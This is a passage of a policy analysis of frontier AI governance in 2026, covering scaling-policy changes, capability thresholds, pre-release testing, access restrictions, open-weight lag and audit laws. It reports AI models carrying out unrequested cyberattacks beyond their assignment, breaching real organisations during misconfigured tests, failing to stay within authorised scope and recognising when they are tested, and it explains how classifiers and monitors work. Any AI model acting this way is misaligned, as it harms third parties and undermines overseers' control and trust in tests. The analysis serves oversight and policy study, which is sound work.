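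The new policy still provides for delay, but only in two situations, both involving a model that meets the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither commitment covers the situation that originally worried Anthropic, in which several companies are at a similar level and one of them is careless.

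On one reading, the change gave up less than it seems, because the old pledge already had an exception. From the second version of the policy onward, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people had still understood the pledge as binding, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered it broken. A commenter in the forum thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

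Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it went ahead. That seems right, but they also identify a real loss. A pause would have been a public and costly signal that a developer considered the danger serious, and a report that concludes the risk is high and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect. The default has also changed, from strong safeguards that Anthropic needed a reason to lower to weaker ones that it needs a reason to raise.

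Developers can still hold back without a pledge. In November 2026, Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from that month to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei did not attribute the decision to any incident. Outsiders can't plan around such a decision, because no published rule would have told them to expect it.

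### Results near the line

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a company can apply a capability threshold when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

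Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and kept only the higher one, which concerns the overall rate of progress. Anthropic no longer had to rule out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold, which it had struggled to do. A threshold that a company can change just as a model arrives offers much less assurance than a fixed one, even though Anthropic may well have been right that the old threshold was badly placed.

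Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The February version covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current version covers models that could functionally replace world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, in work on weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The new threshold requires more help from the model but less severe damage. A model that greatly assisted an expert team without replacing a specialist could therefore meet the old requirement for help but fall short of the new threshold, even with the same test scores.

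The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* describes results that the UK AI Security Institute produced in September 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The targets were simulated, and Astra ran without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyber misuse, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the released product would do this.

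Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. This comparison is still informative, though it combines capability with tendency. Astra may have been more inclined to start attacks, or better at finishing the ones it started. A tester would also need the rate of attempts to separate the two. The answer affects the choice of remedy, because further training might change an inclination, but a model that is merely more competent needs tighter limits on what it can access.

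OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a model because of alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's published thresholds cover capabilities, so it is hard to tell whether its framework required this decision or the company used its discretion.

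Staff may also still use a model inside the company after its release is shelved. Anthropic has begun to address this by restricting internal use. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in November that the company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

### How tests go wrong

An alignment test assumes that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. That assumption weakens if the model can tell that it is being tested. In one OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, according to figures published in September 2025. Testers can look for the problem by comparing the model's behaviour in runs where it shows signs of recognising the test with its behaviour in other runs. They will miss any recognition that leaves no sign, so the true rate could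 be higher. More realistic tests help, but they are also closer to real systems, which creates the risks described below.

Capability tests can also become too easy to measure what a model can do. METR, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI from the inside, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". This problem is easy to spot, because the model succeeds at nearly everything and the estimate becomes a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a model has passed a threshold, but not that it is safely below one, which a developer needs to know before release.

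Other tests caused the harm they were supposed to help prevent. A cyber test should confine the model to practice targets, but staff had set several up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported Anthropic's July disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Meta and Google had disclosed their own cases by September. OpenAI's models had also reached Hugging Face from internal tests that summer.

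No test score would have revealed these events. A model that breaks into a real company during a cyber test may even score well, since breaking in was the task. People have to examine records of what the model did and notice that the target was real, which can take a long time. In Infosecurity Magazine, Neal Swaelens of the security firm Manifold Security complained that companies were reporting such breaches months after they occurred. Dangerous tests therefore also need containment and a plan for failure, and a budget for more testing should include both.

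Outside testers can catch errors that a developer misses, but only if they have access. The UK institute temporarily lost some of its access when the Trump administration blocked non-US testing bodies from working with certain frontier models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even when testers have access, their findings may not affect the decision to release. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the major developers already test before release but objects that failing the tests may have no consequences. Amodei has proposed that regulators should be able to block a release or internal use when the risk is unacceptable, which would take the final decision away from company leaders like him.

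### What a pass is worth

A passed test shows that a particular model, with particular tools and safeguards, did not show the dangerous behaviour under the conditions tested. This is useful evidence, particularly when the testers were skilled and had enough time. How far it supports a release depends partly on the number of test runs and how heavily the model will be used. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day across a million similar daily tasks.

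The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use, but attackers try things that testers did not, and they keep trying after release. Anthropic expects its safeguards against known kinds of biological and chemical weapons to hold, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. A pass on a capability test is more reliable against such attackers than a pass on a safeguard test, because a model that lacks a skill can't be tricked into using it. New tools and better prompting may still uncover skills that the testers missed.

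Testing attracts effort despite these limits because each model has one developer, who can be told to test it and blamed if the test was poor. The release date sets a deadline, and the result is a number that a journalist or minister can compare with last year's. Preparing hospitals for an AI-assisted attack has none of these advantages. Thousands of organisations share the job, no release date forces them to finish, and success may mean that nothing unusual happens.

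Test results could guide that slower work even when the developer withholds the model, because another developer may soon build a similar one. Anthropic's plan to advise policymakers on early detection and response to novel weapons is a small step in this direction. The other three rows of Anthropic's table contain nothing similar.

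## Restricting who may use a model and for what

A developer that releases a model can still control who uses it and what they do with it. The usual measures are usage policies, trained refusals, classifiers, identity checks, access tiers and account removal, and most developers combine several. These measures are mostly prevention, and nearly all get in the way of legitimate users, since a security professional and a criminal may ask a model for the same thing.

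### From usage policies to account removal

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and sometimes sets conditions for risky but permitted uses. It prevents misuse by customers who would rather follow the rules, such as a company whose lawyers read the terms, and it burdens honest users very little. It won't stop a determined attacker, but it gives the developer a standard to train models against and grounds for closing an account. Its effect is hard to measure because the count of violations rises when the developer gets better at finding them, and nobody records the people the policy deterred.

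Trained refusals work on anyone who asks directly for harmful help. They can also hinder cyber defenders, because a model has little beyond the conversation to judge by and can't tell a hired tester from an intruder. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across frontier models.

Testers measure how well a model's refusals hold up by trying to defeat them. In OpenAI's own tests of this kind, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts against Astra, each with the remaining 8.5% chance of success, he would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI's test set is not a random sample of attacks. But the calculation shows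 why a developer would want other safeguards that can detect repeated attempts.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and block the main model's response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its latest models describes a two-stage classifier for cyber misuse. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second model then examines the flagged conversations, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block them.

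The main drawback of classifiers is false alarms, which can outnumber correct blocks even when the classifier is very accurate. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those but blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 99 malicious sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. A developer therefore needs to know both how many malicious sessions the classifier catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

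It also needs to know how long the classifier withstands a skilled attack. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including that of business customers.

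Identity checks give the developer information that a conversation with the model can't provide. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026), for example, lists identity verification, legal attestations and limits on approved uses among the conditions of access to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes it harder for a thief to use their accounts.

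These checks exclude people who can't or won't prove their identity, which may include some independent researchers and small organisations with legitimate uses for the model. Assessing whether the checks work would require figures on how many applicants the developer rejected and how many approved users later misused the model, and OpenAI's announcement includes neither. A developer could also test the checks by hiring people to apply with false credentials and counting how many are approved.

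Access tiers use the results of these checks to give some users more than others. In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters from general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced cyber requests, such as requests to develop a chain of exploits:

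| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because the model still refused 98% of the requests on its own. Blue is meant for other work, such as code review and incident response, which the filters sometimes block by mistake. For the advanced requests, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI admits to Red. The completion rate shows that defenders in Red get answers, but it doesn't measure whether anyone there misuses them.

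Developers remove accounts when other measures have failed to stop a user. Removal prevents the user's next attempt, and it counts as mitigation if an attack is already under way. It works only as long as the developer can recognise the same person under another name, which again depends on identity checks. A mistaken removal is also much worse for users than a mistaken refusal, because they lose the whole service instead of one answer. The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of success. Better measures would be how long misuse continued before removal, how often the same people returned, and how many appeals succeeded.

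As a milder option, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. A mistaken assessment does less harm this way, though the user may find it harder to notice and contest.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity because, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in Daybreak would get the model first, on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it within days.

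The order of release matters less than what each group can do with the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the public version can review code for security problems and patch them, but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. Such an exploit shows that an attacker could use a flaw. A defender may need one to persuade a supplier to act or to check that a patch works, but a criminal may use the same code to start an attack. OpenAI's restriction therefore stops some criminals from using the public version to create exploits, but also makes it less useful to defenders outside the programme.

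OpenAI initially gave full cyber access to a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI chose well, or whether less prominent defenders had a fair chance. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it is confident in the model's calibration. The company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a financial interest in deciding that wider access is safe.

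OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. It warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task run through the API stops instead, which could be expensive for a company that left it running overnight.

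OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. These should be measured together, because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse on the other. But the comparison covers challenging requests in general. The overview doesn't report how often the public version blocks legitimate cyber work, which is what a hospital's security team would most want to know.

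### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September as two versions of one model, with identical weights. Fable is available to the public, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is available to vetted users. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards through a verification programme for life scientists, and at launch it planned another programme to relax the cybersecurity safeguards.

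Customers can also use the model for one purpose without direct access to it. Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it.

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers flagged requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no extra cyber help. This conclusion holds only while the classifiers keep catching requests from people trying to evade them. Anthropic considers evading them extremely difficult but not impossible.

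The previous version, Fable 5, shows how much a cautious launch can restrict some users. Its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer most requests about biology and chemistry, so the average hid a large loss for biologists. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* lists 85% fewer false alarms on harmless medical queries for the new version. This is a big improvement, but without the starting rate, readers cannot tell how many such queries still trigger false alarms.

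Because the weights are identical, comparing the two versions gives a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, were 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Some of the five-point difference may be chance, and the rest would reflect ordinary-looking coding work that the public version does less well.

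Anthropic allows everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Fable blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the original code is hidden. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't. This reasoning makes sense for a bank's private software but is weaker for open-source software, whose code attackers can read too.

The model's test results are a better argument for allowing the search for flaws. On Anthropic's test with open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found at least a basic flaw in 78.7% of trials, and the generally available Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting the flaws, achieving the top score on 17 targets compared with 4 for Opus 5. Blocking Fable from searching for flaws would therefore have withheld little that attackers couldn't get from Opus 5, while blocking exploitation withholds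 most of the new capability.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but the company uses two cyber risk tiers in a separate framework for complying with regulation. It placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but added safeguards anyway because the model was approaching the higher one.

### Models that the developer no longer controls

All these restrictions depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launching them, and later restored it. Nobody can suspend access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users can modify such models, remove their safety controls and run them without a commercial provider. The original developer then has no accounts to check or close, and can do little to enforce its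 usage policy.

Restricting a closed model therefore denies attackers only the abilities that open-weight models lack. Researchers usually express this difference as a lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the date a closed model first scored at least as well as an open model to the open model's release. By this method GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind on one general index. The comparison is with an older closed model, and the leading one was still nine points ahead.

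Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Individual scores are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, scored 151.6 with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored higher than Kimi K2.6 five months earlier, so one model's lag can also differ from the average.

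AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured only cyber capabilities. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the tests consisted of specific cyber tasks and simulated networks.

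Such tests provide no evidence about a model's ability to design a virus or persuade a voter, and the lag probably varies by capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on benchmarks covering five domains. AISI found that the gap in cyber was narrowing, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. A government that wants to know how much time biological safeguards will give it needs a separate estimate based on biological tests.

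Even within cybersecurity, the measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. Axios reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The firms' findings and AISI's could both be right. If newer and older closed models find flaws about equally often, as they did in Anthropic's test, an open model can match the leading models at finding flaws and still be months behind at exploiting them.

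### The value of a few months

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard such restrictions as brittle, but they accept that limiting access might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders more time. If access limits provide at most a few months' delay, they argue, the urgent priority is to invest in resilience before the capabilities become widely available.

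If AISI's range held for Astra, open-weight models would match its cyber abilities between about January and April 2027. That is a large extrapolation from two earlier models, but it gives defenders a date to plan around. The delay helps them most if they can use the restricted model in the meantime to look for flaws that attackers can't yet find as easily. Access tiers make this possible, although a defender who waits four months for approval may lose the whole advantage.

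## Audits, standards and legal duties

Developers design most of the tests and restrictions described so far, and outsiders can rarely see whether developers apply them properly. In an audit, someone other than the responsible team checks whether a developer meets stated rules or claims. Until recently, audits were voluntary. The European Union and several US states have since turned parts of the developers' own safety frameworks into legal duties, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

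### From a standard to a penalty

An audit has little effect by itself, because it needs a standard to check against, for example that no single employee can copy a model's weights. A law or contract requires the developer to meet the standard, and the developer keeps evidence of compliance, such as access logs. The auditor examines the evidence, and a regulator or court penalises the developer if it has not complied.

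California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes a duty on large developers and penalizes breaches, but sets no outside standard. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The developer decides how strict that framework is, so a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. SB 53 also requires no audit, so the state's attorney general would probably learn of a breach from a whistleblower, or only after an incident had caused harm.

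The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an outside auditor, but companies have only promised to act on the auditor's findings and have no legal duty to do so.

Missing evidence is harder to replace than a missing rule. If a developer kept no record of who relaxed a safety filter in March, an auditor in June can report that the record is missing but can't reconstruct what the filter would have blocked.

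### Following a policy and being safe

A developer can follow its policy and still release a dangerous model. Suppose it promises to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to withhold any model that gets more than 80% right. An auditor can confirm that staff asked all 200 questions and that the model scored 74%, so the release followed the policy. But if the questions cover textbook knowledge and the real obstacle for an attacker is laboratory skill, the model may still be dangerous. To discover this, the auditor would need the authority to challenge the questions and run other tests.

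The Illinois audit will mainly check compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as an independent audit of compliance with the Act's framework requirements. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but it still judges the processes against the developer's own intentions.

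It makes sense to start with compliance because two competent auditors should agree on whether staff followed a written rule, but may disagree about whether a model is safe enough. But a compliance audit depends on the policy staying the same. After Anthropic dropped its entry-level research threshold in February, an auditor applying the new policy would have had nothing to report about it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days.

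Mengesha argues that trust in governance declines when policies meet internal compliance standards but fail under real shocks, and that low trust makes later risks harder to manage.

### What a thorough audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Auditors would verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess models for developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. The proposal is still useful because it specifies what each type of audit would miss.

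Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. A developer runs many versions of its models, and an internal research version may have wider permissions than the public product. Settings change after the audit, for instance when someone enables a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still assist with harm when other software chains its actions together. The stored weights may be poorly protected even if the public service is secure, and a thief could run the stolen model without any of the safeguards. An audit of OpenAI's public products alone could easily have missed the danger that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

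The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues emphasise that the cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
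| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

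Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

At both recommended levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A clean result is therefore evidence against carelessness but only weak evidence against fraud. That may be enough for an investor, but it is not enough for a government that suspects a developer of hiding a training run.

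### Duties in force and on the way

The main instruments differ most in whether anyone outside the company must check it and in what a breach can cost.

| Instrument | Start | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Outside model evaluations under the Code of Practice, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
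| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | External auditor or evaluator | None |

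The EU's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a provider can use the voluntary Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, and one that doesn't sign the Code must demonstrate compliance another way.

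Signatories to the Code write a safety framework with tiers of risk, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They also estimate when they might pass their highest tier. Zhang and colleagues point out that authorities could use this estimate to plan a response, so a mainly preventive document also helps with preparedness.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. In all three states, the heaviest duties generally fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a framework, report on new models and report serious incidents to the state. The main addition in Illinois is an audit requirement. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be independent, have suitable experience and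 have access to all necessary materials.

California took a different approach to audits in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The bills increase the supply of credible auditors but do not require any frontier developer to hire one.

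The penalties may be too small to matter much to the largest companies. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's 3% fine would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. In Illinois, an AAL-2 audit might cost about as much as the largest fine for a first violation. A developer could therefore skip its first audit and pay the fine at almost no extra cost, although the fine for a second violation and the bad publicity would make this a poor long-term plan.

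### The White House accord and developments since October

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment and keeps the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of the layers provides for emergency planning outside the company.

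The accord lets the companies decide what the audit involves. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

On 3 December the signatories agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. These dates make the accord easier to monitor, but there is no legal penalty for missing them.

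In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would supply both the standard and the audit that SB 53 lacks, but the legislature has not yet enacted them.

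Congress could also weaken the state laws. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review large developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it could affect the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. Under the bill, the government could block a model only through a federal judge, and only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

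Illinois gives precedence to federal rules in a narrower way. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, SB 315 lets the state accept compliance with federal requirements that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Tam's *United States* reported in late November that Congress had several bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, none of which had become law.

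### Counting the duties in SB 53

SB 53, the law that other states copied, is a good place to look for a bias towards prevention. It lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must address and imposes five other main duties. The table sorts these matters and duties by the timing rule.

| Duty | Kind |
|---|---|
| Framework: incorporate standards and best practices | Cross-cutting |
| Framework: set capability thresholds and assess models against them | Prevention |
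| Framework: apply safeguards according to the results | Prevention |
| Framework: review risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Prevention |
| Framework: use third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Prevention |
| Framework: revisit and update the framework | Cross-cutting |
| Framework: secure unreleased model weights | Prevention |
| Framework: identify and respond to critical safety incidents | Mitigation and preparedness |
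| Framework: set up internal governance | Cross-cutting |
| Framework: manage risks from internal use | Prevention |
| Publish a report on each new model | Cross-cutting |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Preparedness |
| Report critical safety incidents | Preparedness |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Cross-cutting |
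| Protect whistleblowers and give them an anonymous channel | Cross-cutting |

Six duties concern prevention, three concern mitigation or preparedness, and six are cross-cutting. Prevention makes up 67% of the nine that are not cross-cutting, within the 60% to 85% estimated earlier for advice to developers. The framework alone leans further toward prevention, with six preventive matters and one about what happens after an incident. Some classifications are debatable. For example, the statute calls safeguards "mitigations", and a developer could include measures that limit damage after release. Moving that duty out of prevention would reduce the share to 56%.

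SB 53 also guarantees less prevention than the number of duties suggests. The preventive duties require a developer to describe its approach and follow it, but the statute sets no level of risk at which the developer must stop a release. The duty to report incidents, which belongs to preparedness, is one of the least flexible in the law because it has fixed deadlines. But SB 53 does not require the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to write or rehearse a plan for using them.

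Newsom's November recommendations are more evenly divided. Baseline standards, independent testing and a possible cap on AI systems that design their successors are mainly prevention. Wider incident reporting, verified plans for containing a model and state power to order an emergency shutdown are preparedness or mitigation. If California adopts them all, auditors will have reason to check whether a developer can shut its model down, as well as whether it tested the model before release.

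### How audits fail

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, because only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks and a specialist auditor has few other potential clients.

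Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer they audit, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. But the developer still hires the auditor each year, and wanting to be rehired can influence an auditor's report as much as owning shares would. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and, at AAL-3 and above, payment from someone other than the developer. For example, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself.

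Competition on price can have a similar effect. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that those who do the work properly aren't undercut by those who don't. California's registry could help, since AB 1405 includes standards for auditors' independence and integrity. DLA Piper describes a draft Great American AI Act that would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors.

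When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send queries to a model and read its answers. Developers have some good reasons for caution, because someone could steal weights or security plans from an auditor's laptop. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors work on secured devices or on company premises. If a company still refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. The Illinois right to "all necessary materials" will be of little use if the developer makes the final decision about what is necessary.

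Vague criteria let a company pass an audit almost regardless of what the auditor finds. If a company promises only "appropriate" testing in its framework, the auditor has nothing definite to measure, and failing the company anyway invites a dispute. Baselines set by the state would help, as long as someone updates them as models change.

Companies can also produce the right documents without changing how they work, and an auditor who reads only the documents may not notice. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 repeat a sample of the company's tests and interview staff about how decisions are actually made. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning, because regulators had let Boeing certify too much of its own work.

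### Embedded evaluators

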